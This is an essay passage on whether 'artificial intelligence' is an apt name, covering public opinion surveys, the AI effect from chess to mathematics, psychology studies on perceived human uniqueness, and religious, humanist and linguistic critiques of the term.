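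In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. This does not show that people have become less impressed since the earlier Elon survey, because that survey asked only LLM users, and asked them to compare LLMs with themselves instead of with an average person.

The answers also depend on which ability people have in mind. In the YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was better than people at questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% thought it was worse. For creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Some answers reflected party loyalty more than views of AI. Republicans were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than Democrats than to say it was smarter than members of their own party, and Democrats did the reverse.

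None of this shows that the name "artificial intelligence" caused anyone's belief. Elon's first question asked people whether they used "artificial intelligence (AI) large language models", so the survey had no comparison group that hadn't seen the name. Some of the 49% who thought an LLM was smarter than they were may have believed it because of the name. Others may have watched one solve a problem they couldn't, or heard the claim from an advertisement or a friend.

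The influence could also run the other way, with people finding the name apt because the programs impress them. Respondents also don't all mean the same thing by "AI." For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter secondraven asked 500 Americans in October 2025 a standard question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Those who thought of their own daily experience gave almost the opposite answers from those who thought of society.

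A pollster could test the name cheaply by asking a random half of the sample whether "artificial intelligence" is smarter than they are and the other half whether "chatbots" or "language models" are. A difference between the halves would show how the name affects answers, but not whether it changes lasting beliefs.

### Wording compared with use

How much people use AI is more strongly associated with their attitudes than any of the wording experiments would suggest. In Cheng and colleagues' data, use was the strongest predictor of both trust in AI and willingness to adopt it, although warmth and competence predicted trust about equally well. Use and demographic traits together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. The measure of use was crude, since it was based on which of eight names people had heard of or used. One of them, Anthropic, is a company, and two others, Bard and Gemini,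 are successive names for Google's chatbot. In the YouGov poll, too, heavy users of AI were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to rate it above humans at all three kinds of reasoning.

But people who already think well of AI are more likely to use it, so some of this association would exist even if using it changed nobody's mind. Researchers have tested wording in proper experiments, and in the best of them its immediate effect on opinions was close to zero. To compare the effects of use and wording fairly, researchers would have to recruit people who don't use chatbots, give some of them one for a few weeks, vary what it is called, and measure everyone's beliefs before and after. None of these studies did that.

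The experiment with the flattering chatbot comes closest to answering this question, because every participant talked with the chatbot and only the label varied. The basic label made no measurable difference, and even explicit warnings did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. In the 1960s, ELIZA's users likewise credited a program with understanding, although its name didn't refer to intelligence. Using a chatbot therefore seems likely to affect beliefs about it more than the label does, at least for frequent users.

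The name could still matter in a way that no short experiment would detect. Hou and colleagues' participants had heard "AI" for years before the study, and reading a few pages with different verbs could not undo that. The results show how little one more exposure changes. They cannot show what those people would believe if they had grown up with "complex information processing", and there is no longer a comparable group who never heard "AI".

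## How has the word tested ideas of human uniqueness?

Machines had been stronger and faster than people for more than a century before researchers called them intelligent, and few people felt less human as a result. Turing relied on this attitude in 1950, when he explained why his imitation game kept the players out of sight. He did not want to judge a machine by its looks, or "penalise a man for losing in a race against an aeroplane".

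One objection Turing addressed, which he called "Heads in the Sand", is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He wrote that people rarely say this so openly, but "we like to believe that Man is in some subtle way superior". He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, since they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not bother to refute the objection, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate and that people should perhaps look for it in the transmigration of souls.

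People have used intelligence to define themselves, but never speed. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* describes two senses of being human that psychologists have found in people's answers. One covers refinement, civility and rationality, which people think raise them above animals. The other covers warmth, emotion, openness and desire, which people regard as basic human nature. Intelligence belongs to the first sense. Speed belongs to neither, and some animals are faster than people. By 1950 "intelligence" also named the scale on which schools and armies ranked people, so calling a machine intelligent seemed both to give it a trait that set humans apart and to put it in competition with them.

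*Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) offers some evidence that this worry is separate from practical fears. One of its experiments compared people who watched a video suggesting that robots could have a conscious mind with people who watched one suggesting they could not. The first group saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08), but no greater threat to safety or jobs. They also expected to feel more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with robot staff. People can evidently feel that robots blur the boundary with humans and still like them. The evidence is indirect, though, because the videos were about consciousness rather than intelligence.

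The neuroscientist Anil Seth says in Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* that people identify more readily with a language model than with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold does something no unaided person can, but nobody ever thought predicting protein shapes made us human.

### Mazlish's fourth discontinuity

In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt human self-love three blows. Copernicus had moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin had placed people among the animals, and Freud's own work had shown that much of the mind is unconscious. Bruce Mazlish, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added a fourth in an article in the 1960s and then in a book, *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993).

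Mazlish uses "discontinuity" to mean a supposed break between human beings and everything else. Each of the three shocks had replaced one such break with a continuum, leaving only the break between people and their machines. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Fourth Discontinuity*, Mazlish held that people differ from machines only in degree and predicted that the separation would soon end. He also imagined people becoming so mechanical in body and mind that they turned into a new species, *Homo comboticus*. Kirkus Reviews found the book's argument interesting but ultimately unconvincing.

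The history does give people a reason to distrust their claims to be special, since several have turned out to be wrong. But it can't establish the fourth case, about machines, because how far they resemble minds depends on what engineers manage to build, whereas the Earth was already moving before Copernicus and people already had animal ancestors before Darwin. A continuum also leaves room for large differences. People accept that they are related to chimpanzees without concluding that chimpanzees can do everything humans can.

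### The AI effect

People can also defend the idea that humans are unique by changing the test a machine has to pass. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the field's founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), noticed that whenever a computer was made to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. This tendency is now called the AI effect.

The most famous summary of how people redefine intelligence as machines improve comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who helped invent cut, copy and paste. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "Tesler's Theorem": "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said he had been misquoted and that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

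Hofstadter's version is about how a research field's successes stop being called AI as they become ordinary software, while Tesler's is about a human trait. If people define intelligence as whatever machines cannot do, no machine can ever have it, and every new program shortens the list of things that make a person intelligent.

### Chess and go

In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might answer an invitation to play by saying it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

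IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, and it examined about 200 million positions a second. It won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and a match in May 1997. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could get round deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

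Drew McDermott, who had warned his colleagues about wishful names, used the same image in the same newspaper after the 1997 match and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men disagreed about whether "thinking" refers to a result or to a particular way of reaching it, though neither disputed how the machine worked.

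Kasparov's own view changed. In 1996 he wrote that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the table. Later he said Deep Blue was intelligent in the way a programmable alarm clock is, though he added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better.

Go was the obvious next test. A player has roughly 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and strong players could not explain how they judged a position beyond calling it intuition. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at go. The article suggested that such a win would show artificial intelligence becoming as good as the real thing.

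DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. AlphaGo had learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself. Lee said he had thought it was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, until a move in the second game convinced him that it was creative.

Others located human uniqueness in emotion rather than skill. ICAS's *How AI makes us more human* (2020) recalls that AlphaGo didn't laugh or celebrate after beating Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and that its creators turned it off. Ke Jie cried. The article concludes that love makes us human, not the tasks at which AI will beat us. That may be true, but nobody in 1997 had said that playing go well required emotion.

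The sceptics' one good point about go emerged later. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human professional. Pelrine used a plan that another program had discovered, slowly encircling a group of stones while distracting KataGo elsewhere on the board. A competent human player would have noticed the plan, so KataGo's skill was less like a person's than its results suggested.

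### Fluent language

Descartes had proposed conversation as the decisive test much earlier, in 1637, and Turing had accepted it. In June 2022 Hofstadter still thought language models failed it badly. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 when Egypt was transported for the second time across the Golden Gate Bridge, and it gave a date. Hofstadter called the program clueless about how clueless it was.

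About a year later, with GPT-4 available, Douglas Hofstadter did not follow Tesler's Theorem, which he had popularised. He told an interviewer that computers were likely to eclipse humanity soon and that the thought made him feel diminished.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin on how people dismissed each advance in AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching". Monin answered that people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts.

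In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran Turing's game with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. Turing had predicted only that the machine would fool the judge in about 30% of games. A common reply, and one critics of the game had made for decades, was that it measures how well a program imitates people, not how well it thinks. GPT-4.5 did much worse without the persona, which supports the critics, because the persona changed its manner without making it any cleverer.

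### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians also had views on what a machine would lack. In 1908 Henri Poincaré argued that creating mathematics means choosing the few useful combinations of ideas from countless useless ones. He wrote that mathematicians feel the rules for this choice but can hardly state them, and asked how anyone could imagine a mechanical sieve that applied them. In 1989 the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematical understanding is not a computation. As late as September 2024, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, compared working with OpenAI's newest model to advising a mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student.

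On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's LLM. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

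A neural network is arguably the sieve that Poincaré could not imagine, because it learns to sort good candidates from bad without anybody stating the rules. Penrose's argument is harder to refute. He starts from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and argues that mathematicians can see the truth of such statements anyway. A proof that a computer can check follows a set of rules, so a computer that finds a proof of this kind doesn't contradict Penrose, however hard the proof is. But it does remove much of the reason for thinking that great mathematics depends on whatever Penrose believes computers lack.

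After the year's results, some people fell back on the view that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a long search might turn up. An analysis on the forum LessWrong in early December tested this on the 300 most discussed open problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In October, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had already said that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem about the limits of approximation, introduced a completely new construction.

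A better objection is that humans deserve some of the credit. Alpöge steered part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the experts who accepted OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory said that it lacked proper credit for the human work it rests on. But this doesn't show that the machine's share required no intelligence. Some observers moved in the other direction. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of what happened in mathematics.

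### Evasion or correction?

People have sometimes been right to change the test, even though the AI effect sounds like cheating. A person who plays excellent chess can usually also plan a journey and follow an argument because, as Spearman found, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. People therefore reasonably treated skill at chess as a sign of other abilities, but a machine that plays chess well won't necessarily have them.

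Suppose someone in 1979 was sure that a machine with general intelligence would beat the world chess champion, and gave a machine without it only one chance in a hundred. A win would multiply the odds that the machine had general intelligence by 100. Deep Blue showed that fast search was enough to win. Once the person knows this, they should give a machine without general intelligence a chance close to 1 as well, so the next win barely changes the odds.

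Hofstadter's change of mind about chess was a correction of this kind. He had said in advance what a win would imply, and he dropped the claim when it turned out to be false. McCarthy, who had no wish to protect human uniqueness, was disappointed too. He had compared chess to the geneticists' fruit fly, and in 1997 he complained that researchers had in effect bred very fast fruit flies.

The shift looks more like evasion when the new requirement is unrelated to how the machine works, or when nobody would impose it on a person. No one would ask a mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis to show that she could also fall in love. "Just pattern matching" is a serious objection, rather than an expression of disappointment, only if the speaker can name something that pattern matching will never achieve and accepts the result if a program achieves it.

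Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and that such a machine might fail his imitation game. He thought this was a strong objection, but not one to worry about if a machine could pass. For him, failing would prove little. Chess and go programs suggest that passing a narrow test also proves less than people once hoped. That argument is a much weaker defence of human uniqueness against LLMs, because their abilities are much broader.

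Some of the resistance seems to come from a wish to reserve a trait for humans. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) found that people saw less creative value in art when they thought AI had made it, and that the effect was stronger among those who believed only humans can be creative.

### Which traits people call essentially human

Besides studying the AI effect, which concerns judgments of machines, psychologists have tested whether clever machines change what people think about themselves. Most of this work draws on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. If another group catches up on one trait, people can keep their group distinct by giving more weight to a different trait.

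*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) describes a preliminary study in which a human champion's defeat by a machine at Go threatened people's sense that humans are rational and refined. In three further studies, participants prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to regard traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as traits in which humans are superior. In a fourth study, the more people felt humans had lost ground to machines, the more they valued those traits.

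Monin and his student Erik Santoro drew up a list of 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten, including logic, language and memory, as shared with AI, and the other ten, including humour, morality, love and relationships, as distinctively human. In a survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but, as expected, the gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

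About 800 other people then read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to the shared ones, but as Simmons reports, they didn't. Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. (Santoro and Monin call their finding "the AI effect" too, although it is about how people see humans and not about what counts as intelligence.)

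*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, published in BMC Psychology in 2025, partly contradicts this. It describes three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first, which had 240 participants, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. Another read that robots were still primitive, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated abilities such as planning and thought on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 in the group that read about capable robots, 5.01 in the group that read nothing and 5.20 in the group that read about primitive robots.

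The researchers interpret this as people lowering the importance of agency in humanity, but the scale doesn't quite show that because it compares humans with robots. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan may move down the scale because they now consider planning essential to robots, while still thinking it just as essential to humans as before. All three averages were also above the midpoint of 4. In the second experiment, with 350 people, reading about capable robots raised the feeling that the line between humans and machines was blurring from 4.09 to 5.10, but did not change the importance people gave to feelings and desires.

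| Study | What differed between the groups | Traits machines seem to have | Traits machines seem to lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | Whether people compared humans with machines | No drop in importance | Valued more |
| Santoro and Monin | An article on AI or on trees | No drop in importance | More essential to being human |
| *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Capable or primitive robots | Less essential to humans relative to robots | No change |

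The three studies can be reconciled. The Chinese experiments presented both groups with robots, so everyone may already have been thinking of feelings as distinctively human. Santoro and Monin's shared list included abilities such as computing and detecting sounds, which few people had ever considered central to humanity. The studies show that news of capable machines changes how people rank human traits, but none of them varied the word "intelligence", so the news might have had this effect whatever the technology was called.

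Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT was released. In a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, they ask whether people who now use such programs every day still feel threatened. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone questioned people before and after showing them answers from LLMs. Afterwards, participants rated their own ability to act and to feel more highly, but thought both abilities were less unique to humans.

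In the other study, *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 people aged 13 to 19 in late 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents gave humans an average of 8.41 for planning and acting on purpose, and AI 4.63. For feeling, the averages were 8.69 and 2.71. Each extra point on a five-point scale of AI use was associated with a smaller gap between the human and AI ratings, by 0.61 points for planning and 0.79 for feeling. Heavier users rated AI higher but did not rate humans significantly differently. The survey can't establish whether the heavier use or the smaller gap came first, and its measure of AI use included unlocking a phone with one's face.

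Feeling is still the easiest trait to defend as a clear difference between humans and AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and, on average, judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They also rated AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of lifeless objects and ants. Yet the 529 people in Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) ranked ChatGPT above infants and animals on thinking, though still below adults. Planning and acting are not the same as thinking, which may explain much of the difference between the results. People seem more willing to believe that ChatGPT has thoughts than that it has purposes.

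This preference for feeling is not new. In 1950 Turing listed things people said no machine would ever do, including have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, fall in love and enjoy strawberries and cream. Three of these four have close equivalents on Santoro and Monin's list of distinctively human attributes. People's idea of what machines can't do has hardly changed since Turing's time, even though the standard for intelligence has changed several times.

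### Religious replies

*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* includes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or other sciences. Reading about AI weakened religious conviction more than reading about the other sciences did, at least temporarily. But the Catholic Church has a developed account of human intelligence that does not depend on people outperforming machines.

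*Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education, argues that people use "intelligence" in different senses for humans and for AI without noticing. In AI, the word is functional, so a system counts as intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, however it produces them. The note gives Turing's test as the example. It describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person.

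The note takes its account of that faculty from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished *intellectus*, an inward grasp of truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. Both belong to a creature with a body, a history and relationships. The note's examples include an artisan who sees a form in raw material that others miss, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. People also learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and the two offices hold that no device working only with data can match this. They conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and quote Pope Francis's warning that using the word "intelligence" for AI "can prove misleading".

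In the note, the Vatican also warns that if people treat human and artificial intelligence as much the same thing, they may start to value one another for the work they can do. It holds that a person's dignity comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills or achievements, so an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering all have it in full.

Later machines could prove some of these claims wrong but not others. The note says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open that it might later. Its statement that AI stays within a logical-mathematical framework describes how programs work, but doesn't by itself establish what they can produce. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be no evidence against the claim about dignity, because the Church never based human worth on mathematical ability. The note also didn't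 change its criteria in response to AI, since Aquinas drew his distinction some seven centuries before anyone built a computer.

Pope Leo XIV gave the subject greater weight with an encyclical, a formal papal letter that ranks above a note from Vatican offices. The *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests that the pope sees AI partly as another machine age in which employers may value people only for their output.

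Some religious arguments allow for thinking machines. When Turing considered the objection that God gives souls only to human beings, he replied that this seemed to limit God's power. He argued that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp that power than parents do when they have children, and would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing was not impressed by theological arguments, but a believer could accept this one.

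### Humanist replies

Secular writers have also tried to separate human worth from intelligence. Cosmos Institute's *What does it mean to be human now* goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that people are ends in themselves because they can act on principles they give themselves. Their dignity rests on this autonomy, not on intelligence, so a slow thinker has as much dignity as a quick one. But Kant's argument doesn't guarantee that humans are unique, because it applies to any rational being. A machine that really gave itself principles would have the same dignity.

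In *AI and the Human Difference*, McGrath (2023) instead defends a difference in ability, arguing that debates about artificial general intelligence neglect aesthetic sensibility, moral decision-making and above all symbolic thought, by which people make signs meaningful, as they already did in ancient art. This is a fuller account of what people are like than Kant's argument, but it is also easier to challenge, because McGrath will have to explain why people are mistaken if a program one day convinces them that its symbols mean something to it.

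In *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd, Drexel and Elmore ask whether reason defines us or the capacity to love is more essential, and whether making machines that surpass us should exalt or humble us. Participants in the psychology experiments gave more weight to love when they read about AI. This shift is a reason to ask whether they would have given the same answer before the machines improved. Love could still be the right answer, since a threat can make people notice something they had undervalued.

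### A continuum of minds

Some people see no need for a boundary. Scholars at a 1987 Stanford conference called "Humans, Animals, Machines" thought that biology and AI had both reopened questions about human nature, according to Sosna's *General Introduction* to the resulting essays. The biological evidence has grown since. USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* mentions dolphins that call each other by name, apes that make simple tools, and a slime mould that can solve a maze even though it is a single cell with no brain.

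On this view, which George Romanes would have recognised in 1882, there are many abilities, and different creatures and programs have them in different amounts. No line separates the intelligent from the rest, so it is a mistake to ask whether machines have crossed it. This view fits the evidence on abilities well. It also makes defeat at chess or mathematics much less painful, since people's value never depended on being unsurpassed.

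Seeing intelligence as a continuum can also lead people to the biased belief that human minds work like language models, which Capraro (2026) names in *LLMorphism*. When a program produces humanlike language, people infer that their own minds must work the same way. The inference is weak because different processes can produce the same sentence, just as Kasparov and Deep Blue could find the same move.

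Seeing minds in machines may also affect how people treat one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when AI agents show social and emotional abilities, people attribute a more human-like mind to them, but then judge human employees as less human and treat them worse. People still think the agents have less of a mind than humans do, so grouping the two together lowers their opinion of humans. According to PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, the effect comes from the agents' emotional abilities rather than their cognitive ones. The effect also weakened when the agents had abilities no human could have. A machine that seems to care about customers may therefore lower people's view of each other more than one that proves theorems no mathematician could.

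## Is "intelligence" the wrong word?

In January 2026 the linguist Emily Bender wrote that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. A month later, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that LLMs already have general intelligence. Both claims could be true, because Bender was objecting to a name that covers chess programs, face recognition and chatbots, while the four academics were writing about a few of the most capable programs it covers.

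### One name for many technologies

In her encyclopedia article, Bender argues that every general definition of AI fails. If AI means a system that does something only people could do before, the first mechanical calculators were AI. If it means a system that can do anything people can do, someone has to decide what people can do, and no single person can do all of it. She thinks these definitions fail because they rely on human intelligence, which she calls an ill-defined concept based on race science. Cave's history supports her account of how people used the concept, but Spearman's correlations came from the marks of English schoolchildren and don't depend on any theory of race.

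Bender also charges that the word serves those who sell the technology. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that by AI, companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". In a passage from their book *The AI Con* that Voices of VR reproduces, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna say that sellers use the phrase when they will profit from making people believe their technology resembles humans. This profit motive is a good reason to check the sellers' claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

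The lack of a common core doesn't make "intelligence" the wrong word either. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recalls that Marvin Minsky called intelligence a "suitcase word", into which people pack reasoning, perception, planning and other abilities. Sinha compares AI to what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept. Chess, football and patience are all games, although no single feature is common to all games. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has analysed privacy in the same way, and lawyers still use the word "privacy", so the comparison helps the defenders of "AI" at least as much as its critics. A loose word does harm mainly when people assume that what is true of one thing it covers is true of another, as when a hospital trusts a scheduling program because "AI" has proved a theorem.

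### Libraries, markets and agents

A more ambitious criticism is that even the best LLMs are the wrong kind of thing to call intelligent. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that other people have gathered.

A market price, for example, compresses a great deal of scattered information into one number. If frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price of coffee rises and a café owner in Oslo buys less, without knowing about the frost. Yet people don't think of the market as intelligent. Similarly, an LLM compresses an enormous amount of text, and it can rearrange what it has compressed, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with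 thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the program's answers. People see the chatbot as an agent because they are used to learning from fictional agents. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of such characters as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

Farrell and colleagues say that an artificial system could in principle do what intelligent agents do: perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set new goals. But they wrote in March 2025 that LLMs were fundamentally different and that more data and computing power would not change this. They also expected LLMs to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or entirely new.

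That expectation has fared badly. This year's proofs in mathematics solved problems whose answers were not in any library. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to succeed in them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The foundation also cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence, according to the software company MindStudio. In fairness to Farrell and colleagues, developers not only scaled up the old designs but also trained the newer models extensively by trial and error on tasks with checkable results.

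The comparison with libraries still explains where much of an LLM's ability comes from, and it raises good questions about who should be paid for it. But having learned from others doesn't rule out intelligence. Mathematicians also depend on centuries of other people's work, and we still credit them with their proofs. *AI as Social Technology*, a later version of the argument, calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". That claim is easier to defend, because a program can be very good at reaching goals it didn't choose.

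The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that AI systems are agents but not intelligent. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he says that LLMs do statistically what people do semantically, because they work on the form of a text and not on its meaning. In a passage quoted by van Lier, Floridi says that engineers have separated the ability to act from any need to "be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". For example, a lift controller can group passengers so that everyone waits less without understanding why they are in a hurry. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a talk by Floridi, suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are and what their presence demands of people, rather than whether they really think.

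According to two of the best-known criticisms, LLMs are not intelligent, but only Floridi calls them agents. His description fits current products better, because companies now sell programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and comparing them to a card catalogue misses that. But his conclusion that they are not intelligent depends on defining intelligence as requiring understanding. Someone who defines it as effective action can accept everything he says about how the programs work and still call them intelligent.

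### Seven differences in judgment

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the most detailed list of differences. It divides human judgment into seven stages and describes what an LLM does at each one.

| Stage | People | LLMs, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and a social setting | Start from text |
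| Parsing | Perceive objects, people and intentions | Split strings into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on memories, intuitive physics and concepts | Draw on statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason with models of cause and effect | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Must always produce an output |
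| Value | Answer for their judgments and have something at stake | Predict likely words |

In one example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a person who hears "say that again and see what happens" recognises a threat from the speaker's voice and face, which a transcript leaves out. They also cite an experiment in which models answered that a woman should not be harassed to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but could be tortured for the same purpose. Someone who understood the reasons behind a moral rule would be unlikely to give both answers.

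Some of the seven differences are more secure than others. An LLM plainly has no childhood and nothing to lose, but the claims about causes and uncertainty are partly claims about performance, which tests can check. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that when an LLM writes "I'm not sure", the words do not express an internal signal of confidence. Suppose a model's output gives 70% confidence for each of 1,000 answers. If about 700 are right, the stated confidence carries information about the model's reliability, whatever produces it. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models were often well calibrated in this sense on multiple-choice questions.

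Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an LLM's output as a random walk, in which each token is a step taken according to learned probabilities. They conclude that the program has no procedure for arriving at the truth. The description is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A description of a brain as cells passing on electrical signals doesn't mention truth either. Whether a process tracks the truth depends on how its steps fit together, and we can't determine that just from knowing that each step is taken according to probabilities.

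Their warning about users is stronger. They use the word "epistemia" for a condition in which people accept a plausible answer instead of evaluating evidence, and feel they know something as a result. They argue that the problem would remain even if every answer were correct. This seems right for someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and stops there. It applies much less to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the necessary checking can happen outside the LLM, and a separate program checked that proof line by line.

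### Other names

In 2019 the Italian technologist and former member of parliament Stefano Quintarelli proposed replacing AI with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. He asked whether SALAMI would develop emotions, and whether anyone could fall in love with a SALAMI. Bender and other critics repeated the joke, but hardly anyone adopted the name. McDermott had warned that a flattering label makes people believe too much about a program, and a ridiculous label like SALAMI can make them believe too little. If hospitals called their surgeons salami, asking whether a salami could save your life would sound just as absurd, even though surgeons do save lives.

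In March 2022, Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Its staff would instead describe what a particular technology does, name the companies responsible for it, and say so when secrecy prevented anyone from knowing how it works. For example, they would write that employers use software whose makers advertise it as able to label emotions from pictures of workers' faces, rather than that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions. The longer wording makes clear that the software might not work.

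ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and few other organisations seem to have followed Georgetown. That approach works well in a report on one product, but a law that covers thousands of products needs a general term. "Probabilistic automation", which Inie and colleagues used in the title of their experiment on trust, is general enough but has not spread either. Steinbrueck, a campaigner who helped launch a website about AI myths in 2019, was still asking journalists for more precise terms in *Talking about 'AI'* (2026). One of the website's original myths was that "AI" has a clear meaning, and Steinbrueck thinks the term is now more ambiguous than ever.

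The alternatives that did catch on, "chatbot" and "large language model", are more specific than "AI", and people can use them alongside it. Critics have had much more success introducing specific terms like these than persuading people to stop using "AI".

### Intelligence as what a system can do

Defenders of the word usually start from what a system can achieve. The best-known formal version of this argument is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Most of the psychologists' definitions they reviewed describe an individual who succeeds at something in surroundings that are not fully known in advance. From these they drew their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

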